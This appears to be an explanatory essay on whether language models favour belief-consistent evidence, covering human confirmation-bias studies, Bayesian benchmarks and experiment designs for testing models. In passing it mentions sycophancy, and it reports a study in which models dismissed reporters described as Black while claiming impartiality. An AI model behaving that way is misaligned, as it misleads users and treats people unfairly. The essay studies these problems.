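# Do language models favour evidence that fits what they already believe, and why?

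## Why people favour evidence that fits their beliefs, and what that would mean for a language model

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, interpret and remember information in ways that favour what one already believes. Psychologists have studied it in people for more than sixty years. People now use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to read a good deal of evidence for them, so it matters whether the models have a similar bias. One part of confirmation bias is belief-consistent weighing, which means giving evidence for a current belief more weight than equally strong evidence against it.

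### The capital punishment experiment

Much of the later work builds on a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper. They surveyed 151 undergraduates about capital punishment and picked 48 with firm, consistent views, half for the death penalty and half against. Each student read about two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder, one finding that it does and the other that it does not. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The experimenters switched the methods between groups so that neither conclusion always came with the same design.

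The students first saw a card giving only a study's result and said how much it had changed their views. Then they read how the study worked and what its critics objected to, and rated on a scale from −8 to 8 how well the researchers had done it and how convincing it was. On average, supporters of the death penalty rated the quality of the pro-deterrence study at 1.5 and the other at −1.6. Opponents rated both below zero, with the pro-deterrence study at −2.1 and the other at −0.3. The ratings for how convincing the studies were followed much the same pattern. Psychologists call this biased assimilation, meaning that people judge the same mixed evidence as favouring the view they already hold.

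Lord and colleagues also reported that the two camps moved apart. Supporters said they had become more favourable to the death penalty, by an average of 1.5 points, and opponents said they had become more opposed to it, by an average of 1.7. This became the study's best-known result, and it suggested that showing people balanced evidence could make a disagreement worse.

In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) gave 118 people recruited online in 2014 the same pair of studies in the same format, with the dates updated, and found nearly the same pattern of ratings.

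| | 1979, supporters (24) | 1979, opponents (24) | 2014, supporters (50) | 2014, opponents (68) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality: pro-deterrence study minus the other | 3.1 | −1.8 | 3.24 | −2.81 |
| Convincingness: pro-deterrence study minus the other | 3.2 | −2.2 | 4.10 | −2.22 |
| Self-reported change in attitude to the death penalty | 1.5 | −1.7 | 2.58 | −3.06 |

People rate studies on other topics in a similar way. In *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, a 2014 study of about 660 people, those who believed that violent video games do harm rated a study finding an effect at 4.71 and one finding none at 3.21, while sceptics rated the first at 3.36 and the second at 4.15. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto and colleagues, 2018) pooled experiments on political bias and found a modest but consistent effect, with an average correlation of 0.245 and no real difference between liberals and conservatives.

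The last row of the table appears to reproduce the finding that the two sides move apart, but its figures are people's own estimates of how much they had changed. Guess and Coppock report that no replication found the two sides diverging when researchers instead measured attitudes before and after and took the difference. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) did find divergence on capital punishment, but again in the change that people reported. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that a real shift from a moderate to a more extreme view occasionally happens after mixed evidence.

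Every student in the original study also read one study on each side, so there was no group with different evidence to compare them with. Guess and Coppock randomly assigned 686 people to different pairs of reports. Some pairs had two studies finding deterrence, some had two finding that executions go with more crime, and others had mixed or inconclusive results. Reading two studies that found deterrence, rather than two that found more crime, raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale, among both supporters and opponents. Across their three experiments, which also covered gun control and the minimum wage, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the information, although only 11 of them were statistically significant.

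In their capital punishment figures, each side's belief if anything shifted more in response to evidence against its own view, which is not what one would guess from the ratings. A report against deterrence lowered supporters' belief in it by 0.36 points and opponents' by 0.20, while a report in favour raised opponents' belief by 0.31 and supporters' by 0.12. This difference deserves little weight, because someone already near the bottom of a scale has little room to go lower.

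The optimistic reading may not hold for every person or every belief. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that averages can hide a minority who hold their view more strongly after seeing evidence against it. Velez and Liu point out in *Confronting Core Issues* that most of the reassuring results come from hot-button issues chosen by researchers, which may not involve a person's most deeply held beliefs.

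People can rate a study as poor and still move towards its conclusion. Rating evidence is different from updating on it, and an experimenter can test a language model on either. A model that rates a study lower because it contradicts the model's beliefs shows biased assimilation in the 1979 sense, but that rating doesn't show whether the model's answer to the underlying question moved too little.

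### Expectation, discomfort and surprise

Seth Herd, who had spent years in cognitive neuroscience working on the brain basis of biases such as confirmation bias, argued that it works in two ways. He was replying to *Which biases are most important to overcome*, a thread on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. First, supporting evidence comes to mind more easily because a belief tends to have stronger associative links to the evidence for it. Second, and Herd thought more powerfully, people feel a flicker of discomfort at evidence against a belief they care about, since following it up could mean admitting a mistake and rethinking everything connected with the belief, so they turn their attention elsewhere. In Herd's account, the brain estimates how good or bad an outcome will be and uses those estimates even for tiny decisions about what to attend to.

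Another commenter preferred to keep the name "confirmation bias" for the effect of expectation and "motivated reasoning" for the effect of discomfort. In this commenter's description, our expectations shape how we process information and make confirming evidence more salient, so we update on it more. The commenter found this puzzling, because they would expect the brain to prioritize surprising information, since it can learn the most from it. Herd praised the questions but did not have time to answer them properly.

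Predictive processing, a family of theories on which the brain constantly predicts its input and passes on mainly the errors, is consistent with the commenter's hunch. There are three candidate patterns. In expectation-driven salience, evidence stands out, and so counts for more, because it was expected. In motivated avoidance, people ignore, attack or leave unused the evidence whose conclusion they do not want. In surprise-driven attention, evidence stands out because it was unexpected.

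Expectation and motive are hard to separate in people. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) defines motivated reasoning as being more likely to reach the conclusions one wants to reach, an idea psychologists usually trace to Ziva Kunda. But people mostly want to keep believing what they already believe. Herd also makes this point, and so uses "confirmation bias" and "motivated reasoning" almost interchangeably. A supporter of the death penalty who reads a study finding that it deters murder both expects and welcomes the result, so either expectation or motive could explain why they rate the study highly.

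In *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research*, Oeberst and Imhoff (2023) list 17 biases that psychologists have mostly studied separately. They propose that each could come from a prior belief plus a general tendency to process information in line with it, and that six basic beliefs are enough to explain the whole list. In the hostile media effect, for example, partisans on both sides see the same news report as slanted against them. On this account, someone who believes "I make correct assessments of the world" and reads a report that disagrees with them will tend to conclude that the report is at fault.

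Oeberst and Imhoff argue that people can favour evidence that fits their beliefs without being motivated to. They cite experiments in which people favoured a hypothesis although they had no stake in it, and others in which people did so while trying to be fair. If they are right, a system without wishes could still show the bias. Their proposal does not settle how the bias happens, because "belief-consistent processing" covers attention, perception, evaluation, memory and search. At the evaluation stage alone, a person might ignore evidence, discount it or reinterpret it. Oeberst and Imhoff also claim only that their proposal would be enough to predict these biases, and they leave room for other causes.

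### What a model has in place of a belief

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first train it to predict the next token in a huge body of text, then to answer questions and follow instructions. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes. To write an answer, the model chooses a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

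The context is the text a model processes when it answers, including the prompt and its own earlier replies. In ordinary use, the model's weights do not change during a conversation, so a newly pasted study can affect its answers only through the context. In-context updating is a change in a model's answer or confidence caused by text in the context, with no change to its weights. Suppose someone asks a model whether the death penalty deters murder, then asks again in a new conversation with a study pasted above the question. If the study shifts the answer from "probably not" to "possibly", that is in-context updating, and the old answer returns when the study is removed.

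Oeberst and Imhoff define a belief as a hypothesis about some aspect of the world that comes with a notion of its accuracy. Such a belief can be false, unreflective, untestable or held with any degree of certainty. For a language model, the word may simply mean a tendency to assert a claim with some level of confidence, which doesn't imply consciousness or conviction. A trained belief is a claim that a model asserts because of its training, without any evidence in the context. A model can also pick up a belief from the conversation, for instance by committing to an answer in an earlier reply.

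Researchers can measure such a disposition in several ways. They can ask a true-or-false question and look at the probabilities the model gives to the tokens "True" and "False". If these are 0.6 and 0.2, with the rest spread over other tokens, the confidence in "True" is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. They can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. Or they can ask the same question a hundred times, with some randomness in how the model picks tokens, and count how often it answers "True".

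Token probabilities, stated percentages and repeated sampling can give different measures of a model's confidence. A model may write "90% sure" and still give the opposite answer in a third of repeated runs. Token probabilities are fine-grained, but they can shift with the wording of the question, and many companies do not let outsiders see them. Stated percentages are easy to collect from any model, but they tend to bunch at round figures, which can hide small shifts. Repeated sampling suits models that write out their reasoning before answering, because the reasoning has often nearly determined the next token by the time the model reaches its answer, and the uncertainty lies in which line of reasoning it took. The choice of measure can affect the findings of a study of bias. If a pasted article moved the token probabilities a good deal but left the stated percentage unchanged, a researcher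 who measured only the percentage would report that the model had resisted the evidence.

### What each explanation would look like in a model

If expectation-driven salience holds, text to which the model gave a high probability will influence its answer more than equally strong text to which it gave a low probability, whether or not anything in its training or instructions favours the conclusion. If motivated avoidance holds, the model will discount, attack or leave out evidence because of the conclusion it supports, and will do so more when training or the situation gives it more reason to avoid that conclusion. If surprise-driven attention holds, the low-probability text will have more influence, and evidence against a belief will, if anything, get too much weight.

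Possibly none of the three applies. A model might change its beliefs about as much as the evidence warrants under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It might also change them too little or too much, regardless of which side the evidence supports. A model that ignores everything in the prompt, for example, makes this error without favouring evidence that fits its beliefs.

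In the LessWrong thread, Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked Herd how one would design an AI agent free of the bias. Herd, who had not thought about the question before, expected models to have some bias from association, because human language probably contains the same lopsided links between beliefs and supporting evidence. Herd expected less motivated reasoning than in people, since a model probably does not choose what to think by estimating how rewarding each thought will be. Training on human approval complicates this expectation, and Herd suggested that the nearest thing to a motive in a model may be sycophancy, which means moving an answer toward what the user seems to believe or want, further than the user's words justify as evidence. Herd also wondered whether anyone had run tests that could tell associative bias and motivated reasoning apart.

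All of this concerns how readers weigh evidence they already have. Herd suspected that how people search for evidence distorts their beliefs more, and that beliefs go wrong mainly because someone has spent far longer looking at one side. An AI agent with a web browser could go wrong in the same way. If it searches for "evidence that the death penalty deters murder", it may weigh every page it finds impeccably and still end up with a lopsided view. Coppock, in a later book on persuasion, makes the same distinction for people, between choosing what to read and processing it. An experimenter can remove that choice by giving every model the same documents.

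Readers can still search their memory for objections, and the 1979 figures offer some evidence that they do. When the students had seen only the bare results, supporters and opponents of the death penalty both reported moving towards the result on the card. The two groups diverged after reading the methods and the critics' complaints. Supporters then reported a shift in favour of the death penalty even from the study that found no deterrence. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can also come up with objections, and may come up with more against one side's evidence than the other's.

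## How to tell biased weighing from sensible use of prior knowledge

Someone who changes a belief only a little in response to evidence against it may be biased, or may have good reason to doubt the evidence. To tell which, an experimenter needs to know how much an unbiased reader would have changed the belief. The usual benchmark is Bayes' rule.

### Bayes' rule in log-odds

Suppose a reader gives a claim a 75% chance of being true. That probability is the prior, and the probability the reader gives the claim after seeing some evidence is the posterior. Odds express the same belief as a ratio, here 0.75 to 0.25, or 3 to 1. The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Under Bayes' rule the posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication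 into addition:

logit(posterior) = logit(prior) + log(likelihood ratio)

Here logit(p) is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, evidence of a given strength shifts every prior by the same amount, up if it supports the claim and down if it opposes it.

Equally strong evidence for and against a belief can change its probability by different amounts. If a reader starts at odds of 3 to 1 (a probability of 0.75), supporting evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises the odds to 6 to 1 (0.857). Equally strong opposing evidence lowers them to 1.5 to 1 (0.60). The reader updated correctly in both cases, but the probability rose by 11 points in one and fell by 15 in the other. A researcher who compared the raw changes would wrongly conclude that the reader overreacts to contrary evidence. This may partly explain why Guess and Coppock saw somewhat larger shifts in response to evidence against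 people's views, if answers on a seven-point scale behave at all like probabilities.

To describe readers who depart from the rule, one can give the prior and the evidence a weight each:

logit(posterior) = d · logit(prior) + b · log(likelihood ratio)

For an unbiased reader, d and b are both 1. A reader with d below 1 gives the prior too little weight and moves towards 50% even when the new text is uninformative. A reader with b below 1 responds too little to evidence, whichever side it supports. Belief-consistent weighing means that b is higher for evidence that supports the reader's belief than for evidence that opposes it. The table shows what several readers with a prior of 0.75 would believe after reading evidence with a ratio of 2. The last column shows what they would believe after reading one piece for the claim and one against it together.

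| Reader | Irrelevant text | Supporting | Opposing | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.75 | 0.857 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Half weight to opposing evidence only | 0.75 | 0.857 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Half weight to all evidence | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Half weight to the prior (d = 0.5) | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Too much weight to the prior (d = 1.16, b = 0.75) | 0.78 | 0.857 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

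Seeing one piece of evidence for the belief and an equally strong piece against it should leave the reader at 0.75, where they started. The reader who halves the weight of only the opposing evidence ends up at 0.81, while the reader who halves the weight of all evidence is stubborn but returns to 0.75.

The reader in the bottom row treats both sides' evidence alike, and its only fault is that it relies too heavily on the prior. Yet its answers after supporting and after opposing evidence exactly match those of the reader with one-sided weights. Experimenters who collected only those two answers could not tell which fault they had found. Adding an irrelevant text of similar length would distinguish the two readers, since the one-sided reader would stay at 0.75 and the other would rise to 0.78.

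*Belief Bias Identification* (Gonzalez-Fernandez, 2026) shows how much this kind of confusion can matter in studies of people. Participants guessed the percentage of red balls in an urn, chosen from 99 urns with different mixtures, and reported a whole distribution of beliefs after each of two sets of draws. When the statistical model allowed only for neglect of the prior and overreaction to evidence, the group appeared to show both. When the statistical model also allowed for other biases, the group still showed neglect of the prior, but there was no longer evidence of overreaction. The most common bias in individuals was the hot-hand fallacy, which here means reading too much into a streak. A language model given five articles in a row on the same side might do something similar, and a researcher could mistake that for a preference for that side.

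### Predictable updates

Bayes' rule also implies that the confidence a reader expects to have, on average, after seeing new evidence (the posterior) should equal their confidence now (the prior). If you expect tomorrow's article to make you more confident, for example, you should already be more confident today. Researchers can check for this property, called the martingale property, without knowing how strong each piece of evidence is.

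In the running example, suppose the evidence comes from a test that gives the right answer two times in three. A reader whose belief is at 0.75 expects a supporting result with probability 0.583 and an opposing one with probability 0.417. A supporting result is more likely but moves the belief less, raising it to 0.857, while an opposing result lowers it to 0.60. The average updated belief is therefore 0.583 × 0.857 + 0.417 × 0.60 = 0.75, the same as the starting belief. For a reader who gives opposing results half weight, the average is 0.783, so even before seeing a result, that reader can expect to become more confident.

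He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a measure for language models. They take a model's belief at the start of its answer and again at the end, after it has reasoned or met outside evidence, and repeat this over many questions. Then they fit a straight line:

change in belief = slope × prior + constant

The martingale property requires a slope of zero. A positive slope means that the model tends to raise the probability of claims it already favoured and lower the probability of claims it doubted. He and colleagues call this belief entrenchment and report that it is widespread. Their method is convenient because it doesn't require knowing the right answers.

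However, the martingale property describes what readers expect given their own beliefs. It carries over to an average across questions only if the priors are accurate and the evidence arrives as often as it would in the world, and experiments easily break these conditions. If an experimenter hands out equal numbers of supporting and opposing documents, an unbiased reader at 0.75 falls to 0.73 on average and one at 0.25 rises to 0.27, giving a slope of about −0.09. Underconfident priors make the slope positive instead. If a model assigns 75% to claims that turn out true 95% of the time, representative evidence will tend to push it upwards even if it weighs that evidence correctly. This is a real concern, since He and colleagues themselves describe language models as often poorly calibrated. Random error in measuring the prior lowers the slope, because a measurement that is too high by chance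 tends to drop the next time.

A slope of zero doesn't show that a model weighs evidence fairly either. A model that ignores everything it reads never changes its answers, so its slope is zero. Neglecting the prior produces a negative slope, which can cancel the positive slope from one-sided weighing, and a uniform drift towards "yes" affects only the constant. The regression seems best suited to flagging models and tasks for closer study. To find out whether unequal weighing is responsible, an experimenter still needs evidence of known strength.

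### When distrust is sensible

The main objection to the idea of confirmation bias is that people ought to doubt reports that contradict what they know. Slate Star Codex's *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* gives the example of a friend who says a coyote walked past her house in Berkeley. You believe her, because coyotes live in the hills nearby. If she says it was a polar bear, you assume she is mistaken, lying or hallucinating.

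You can give the friend's report of a polar bear in the street full weight and still disbelieve it. Suppose the chance of a bear being there is one in a million, and she is a hundred times more likely to report one if it is there than if it isn't. Her report then raises the chance to only about one in ten thousand. With the same ratio and a one-in-ten chance of a coyote, her report would make you 92% sure of the coyote. As one commenter on the post rightly said, even a very rational person can start from a bad prior, and the fault to look for is a large asymmetry in weighing later evidence.

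The harder version of the objection is that when you are unsure whether a source is reliable, what it tells you is also evidence about its reliability. Pilgrim, Sanborn and colleagues (2024), in *Confirmation bias emerges from an approximation to Bayesian reasoning*, model this with a source that is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. A reliable source is right 75% of the time, and an unreliable one is right half the time. The reader starts 80% sure of the claim. Under Bayes' rule, the reader's probability that the source is reliable rises from 0.50 to 0.57 if the source agrees with the claim and falls to 0.41 if it disagrees. So a perfectly rational reader rates the disagreeing source lower, as the students in the 1979 death penalty experiment did.

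However, the same reader gives the two reports equal weight. Averaged over both kinds of source, a report is correct with probability 0.625 and wrong with probability 0.375, so its likelihood ratio is 1.67 in either direction. Belief in the claim rises to 0.87 or falls to 0.71, which are equal steps in log-odds. The reader trusts a source less after it disagrees with them, but this does not justify a smaller step, because the calculation already includes that disagreement.

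Bias appears in the model when the reader remembers only two separate numbers after each report, one for the claim and one for the source, and loses track of how they depend on each other. A second report from an agreeing source then counts at a ratio of 1.79, and one from a disagreeing source at 1.52, when the correct figure is 1.56 for both. The reader trusts the source more because it matched the belief, then forgets this and uses that trust to support the same belief. Lord, Ross and Lepper identified much the same error in their students. The distortion is small at each step, but it accumulates. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulations, two such readers who start at 0.8 and 0.2 move further apart after reading the same conflicting sources, while readers who keep track of the dependence do not.

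Pilgrim and colleagues find some support for this in an older experiment by Redlawsk, who simulated a presidential election. People who judged information as it came in liked their favoured candidate more after reading negative material about them. Those he told to remember the material because they would have to justify their choice liked the candidate less. Redlawsk attributed the difference to the second group's stronger wish to be accurate, but the experiment can't show whether his explanation or Pilgrim and colleagues' is right.

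For language models, this suggests presenting the same documents all at once in one condition and one at a time in another, with a written verdict after each document. A model with every document in its context could in principle weigh them jointly, but an agent that keeps only brief notes, such as "this site seems unreliable", no longer has the reason for that judgement and may be more prone to the error. Experimenters should also ask the model how reliable a source is before it learns what the source found.

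It is sometimes right to weigh evidence unequally. If a supporter of the death penalty believes that researchers lean against it, a study that finds deterrence is more informative to that person than one that finds none. Likewise, a model may have learned from its training text that claims of miracle cures mostly come from unreliable websites, and giving those pages less weight is a sensible use of that knowledge. A fair test therefore attaches the same source to both conclusions.

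Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, show how to measure distrust separately. A model has to work out which of two urns someone is drawing chips from, one mostly red and the other mostly blue. Another participant draws a chip and reports its colour, and the model must first say how reliable it thinks the reporter is. If a share p of the red urn's chips are red, and the reporter is truthful with probability q, then a report of "red" has a likelihood ratio of

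(1 − p + q(2p − 1)) / (p − q(2p − 1))

With p at 0.75, a chip shown directly to the model has a ratio of 3. If the chip is instead reported by someone who is truthful 80% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.86, and at 50% the report carries no information. An experimenter can use the model's stated reliability for a source to calculate how far its answer should move, then check whether the difference between the actual and calculated movement favours one side.

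Some distrust in this study was clearly unwarranted. Given identical reports, models treated the report as worthless in 17% of sessions when the reporter was described as a white elementary-school boy and in 77% when he was described as Black, often giving impartiality as the reason. When models did assess reporters described as Black, they trusted them slightly more than those described as white. An analysis that dropped the sessions in which models refused to assess the reporter would therefore have missed the problem. A study of confirmation bias could make the same mistake if it excluded runs in which a model declined to use contrary documents.

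### What the human studies could not separate

In *Biased Belief in the Bayesian Brain*, Tappin and Gadsby (2019) apply the rational-distrust objection to the classic experiments. They point out that these experiments mostly recorded ratings of evidence. They also note that the experimenters randomly assigned the evidence but not the participants' motives, so the design can't separate the effect of wanting something to be true from the effect of already believing it.

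They borrow an example from the political scientists Gerber and Green. You have reviewed an employee's work, and a dozen co-workers have told you that he is doing badly. Then another co-worker says he is very capable. You had no reason to trust this person less than the others, but the earlier evidence makes this opinion much more likely to be wrong. A psychologist who saw only your low rating of that opinion might call it bias.

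Tappin and Gadsby do not conclude that people are good Bayesians. A Bayesian model can fit almost any behaviour if researchers have enough freedom to choose its priors and likelihoods, so a good fit is weak evidence that people reason this way. The same problem weakens the objection that the reader distrusted the source for good reason, which can explain any result unless someone measured that trust beforehand.

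They also complain that experiments record how probable a subject thinks a claim is, but not how firmly the subject holds that estimate. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) illustrates the difference with coin tosses. An observer who starts with no idea of a coin's bias and sees k heads in n tosses should give the next toss a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of landing heads. Two heads in two tosses give 0.75, and so do 74 heads in 98. If the next toss lands tails, the observer with the short record should drop to 0.60, but the one with the long record only to 0.743. If a language model says "75%" about two different topics and then revises those estimates by different amounts, it may just have more evidence behind one of them.

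Experimenters can assign beliefs to models at random, which they can't do with people. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) keeps the current evidence about each hospital patient fixed while telling the model that the earlier estimate of risk was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Any difference between the answers must come from the supplied estimate. An unbiased reader would also give a higher answer when the prior is higher, so a difference shows bias only if the answer moves by more or less than Bayes' rule requires.

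### Ambiguous evidence

In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Dorst goes further and argues that predictable updates can be rational. He starts with a puzzle in which you must decide whether a few letters with gaps can be completed to make a word. If you find a word, you know the answer is yes. If you don't, there may be no word or you may have missed it, and it isn't obvious how confident you should be. Finding a word raises your confidence that there is one by a lot, while failing to find one should lower it only a little, so on average you can expect it to rise.

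Dorst thinks that searching for flaws in a study works the same way. In one of his examples, a study has a 50% chance of containing a flaw, and a reader who looks has a 50% chance of finding the flaw if there is one. A reader who finds a flaw becomes certain that the study has one. If there is no flaw, the reader's rational confidence that there is one falls to a third. If there is a flaw and the reader misses it, Dorst sets the rational confidence at two thirds. The average confidence after searching is then 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.583, up from 0.5 before. People look harder for flaws in studies they disagree with, so many such searches can push two people's opinions further apart, even though each person expected each search to make their beliefs more accurate.

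The argument depends on that two thirds. On the standard Bayesian view, a reader who searched and found nothing has the same evidence whether or not a flaw was there, so their confidence should drop to a third in both cases, which brings the average back to 0.5. Dorst replies that rational people can be unsure what their own evidence supports. He also concedes that someone choosing a lifelong policy would expect to be more accurate by examining both sides equally. In the human studies he cites, getting people to scrutinize both sides equally prevented biased assimilation, but telling them to be accurate did not.

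Dorst's argument might justify a language model's one-sided weighing of evidence when the evidence is a long article and the model has to find its weaknesses, but not when the evidence is a row of coloured chips from a known urn. Researchers could run both kinds of test. If a model is even-handed about chips and one-sided about articles, they should examine how it searches for objections. For instance, they could plant the same number of flaws in the articles on each side and count how many flaws the model raises for each.

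### Separating expectation from motive

None of this shows which explanation of any bias is correct. To tell expectation-driven salience from motivated avoidance, an experimenter has to vary how expected the evidence is independently of how welcome it is.

A test could use reports about an invented water filter. Earlier test results make it either 75% or 25% likely that the filter works, and the model's job is either to get the filter approved or to get it withdrawn. The model then reads one new laboratory result, for or against the filter, always with a likelihood ratio of 2. A favourable result is expected if the earlier results were good, and it is welcome if the model's job is to get the filter approved. The two starting probabilities, two jobs and two possible results make eight versions, so each combination of expected or unexpected with welcome or unwelcome occurs once with a favourable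 result and once with an unfavourable one.

| Account | Expected, welcome | Expected, unwelcome | Unexpected, welcome | Unexpected, unwelcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased updating | full weight | full weight | full weight | full weight |
| Expectation-driven salience | more | more | less | less |
| Motivated avoidance | more | less | more | less |
| Surprise-driven attention | less | less | more | more |

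The entries refer to b, the weight on the evidence in log-odds, and "more" and "less" compare the cells within a row. If expectation and motive both operate, evidence that is both expected and welcome should count most, evidence that is neither should count least, and the mixed cells should fall in between. It is important to use log-odds because unexpected evidence moves even an unbiased reader further in raw probability, which would make correct updating look like extra attention to surprising evidence.

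The two middle cells of the table are the most informative. Bad news that the model predicted should get a lot of weight if expectation drives the bias, and little if motive does. If surprise drives attention, unexpected good and bad news count equally.

The hard part is giving a model something like a motive, because a model told to win approval may state high confidence just to play the advocate, whatever it has just read. The experimenter can measure this effect by having the model answer after reading an irrelevant text, and then subtract it. A model may also give evidence less weight without paying it less attention. Tappin and Gadsby describe a theory that people process unwelcome information in more detail and become less sure of it as a result. A model might likewise examine a contrary report closely and then barely change its view.

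### What a good test controls

Invented content, like the water filter, keeps out the model's prior knowledge. With a real drug, the training data may include a trial's later retraction, which would justify discounting the trial. But invented content can't be used to study beliefs formed in training. For those, the best available substitute is probably a pair of documents with the same source, method and wording but opposite results.

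The evidence on the two sides must also be equally strong. Problems about urns and coins guarantee this because the likelihood ratio follows from the stated numbers. Both sides must also be presented in the same format. *Same Answer, Different Future* points out that a list of coin tosses and a summary of its counts are the same evidence. If a model reacts more to one than to the other, an experiment that put the supporting evidence in lists and the opposing evidence in summaries would find a bias unrelated to the model's beliefs.

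Some models may tend to answer "yes" or "true" whatever the question. If the model's initial answer to every test question is "yes", this tendency will look like the model sticking to its belief. The experimenter should therefore either choose questions so that the model's initial answer is "no" for half of them, or ask each question in both forms, once about whether the filter works and once about whether it fails.

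Finally, the model's stated confidence needs to be able to rise or fall by a measurable amount. At a prior of 0.98, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 should raise the answer to 0.99 if it supports the belief, or lower it to 0.96 if it opposes it. A model that states its confidence in steps of five percentage points would probably show no change in either case. Using priors between about 0.2 and 0.8 avoids most of this problem, but it excludes the beliefs that models hold most firmly.

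## How far evidence in the prompt moves a model

It helps to know how much weight a model gives to evidence in general before asking whether it gives less to evidence against its beliefs. A model can look stubborn because it under-reacts to all evidence, or open-minded because it neglects its prior beliefs, even if it doesn't favour either side. Researchers have measured this baseline in several ways since 2025, and they disagree about whether models react too little or too much.

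### Coin flips

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave small open models a series of coin flips as text and measured the probability of "heads" as the next word. Before seeing any flips, every model favoured heads. Telling a model how often the coin landed heads helped little, especially if the model had not been trained to follow instructions. Showing it flips worked better. Three flips noticeably improved the predictions, but even 100 did not bring them fully into line with the coin. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the models update in a roughly Bayesian way and that most of their errors come from bad priors.

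That conclusion needs a qualification, because their formula fitted the models well only when it gave older flips less weight. The formula keeps running counts of heads and tails, and multiplies both by a factor γ before adding each new flip. Ordinary Bayesian updating has γ = 1, but the best-fitting values ranged from 0.31 to 0.91. With γ below 1, the total count settles at about 1/(1 − γ), so the model with the highest γ behaved as if it had seen only about 11 flips, and the one with the lowest as if it had seen one or two. But the coin in this test switched from 75% heads to 25% heads halfway through, and a sensible observer who suspected a switch would also discount old flips.

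In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven open models 100 coin flips, one per turn of a conversation. The models' predictions moved in the right direction, but the smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones often went too close to 0 or 100%. Some of this overshooting may have come from the prompt, which asked the model to predict the next flip. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best single guess is always heads, so a model could put nearly all its probability on "heads" without misjudging the coin. The smaller models could also give visibly different answers when the same flips arrived in a single prompt.

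### How many observations a belief is worth

A prediction alone does not show how firmly the model holds it, as in the earlier example of short and long records of coin tosses. *Same Answer, Different Future*, by Li and colleagues, separates a belief's content (what it predicts now) from its weight (how many new observations it is worth).

They gave nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, evidence about a coin in one of two forms. A record lists the outcomes one by one, while a summary only gives the number of heads and tails. They then added new flips, by default sixteen, of which either 25% or 75% were heads, and asked about the coin again. After repeating this with different starting evidence, they fitted a line:

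new prediction = c + a · (old share of heads) + S · (new share of heads)

The slope a measures how much of the old belief survives, and S measures how strongly the new flips move the answer. If m is the number of new flips, the weight of the old belief is

w = m · a / S

If an ideal observer has seen 64 flips and then sees 16 more, the formula given earlier says it should predict heads with probability (total heads + 1)/82, so a is 64/82 and S is 16/82. The weight w is then 16 × 4 = 64, which matches the number of old flips. A model with a weight below 64 over-reacts to the new flips, and one with a weight above 64 under-reacts. Squeezing all of a model's answers towards 50% doesn't change w, because w is a ratio.

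Across the nine models, 64 observations counted as between 20 and 53 observations when presented as a record, and as between 9 and 151 when presented as a summary. Li and colleagues asked either for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or for the probability of heads on the next toss. An ideal observer would give the same answer to both. The table shows the weights for five of the larger models.

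| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

After a record, all of these models over-react to new flips. After a summary, Qwen3-32B appears to under-react when the question is about the next 100 tosses and to over-react somewhat when it is about the next one. It therefore makes little sense to say that a model under-reacts to evidence without specifying the form of the evidence and the question. The largest models come no closer to 64 than the smallest.

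The form of the new evidence also matters. Sixteen new flips moved the models' estimates about twice as far when the text gave them as a count as when it listed them. When the experimenters added the new flips to the end of the old record's line, rather than on a separate line, the flips had almost no effect on next-outcome predictions in the three models they could test this way.

Li and colleagues propose that the models keep an answer without keeping the evidence behind it. On this account, a model has no running count of what it has seen. It makes a new estimate from the text in its context each time it answers, so the firmness of its belief depends on this re-reading. When a model answers directly from a summary of coin flips, it can easily pick up the proportion of heads but miss the number of flips.

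Several experiments support this. In one, the researchers blocked Llama-3.1-8B from looking back at the first 48 outcomes of a 64-flip record. Its belief kept only 34% of its content and 29% of its weight, even though the model had processed the remaining outcomes with the earlier ones in view. In another, they used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activations, which could make the model predict heads as if it had read a different record. In two 8-billion-parameter models, sixteen new flips nearly erased the change, while an unrelated passage about a library left it in place. In Qwen3.8-27B, however, a belief created by steering survived new flips about as well as one formed by reading a record. This may be because most of that model's layers carry a running state forward instead of looking back at earlier text, but no other model in the study allowed a proper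 comparison.

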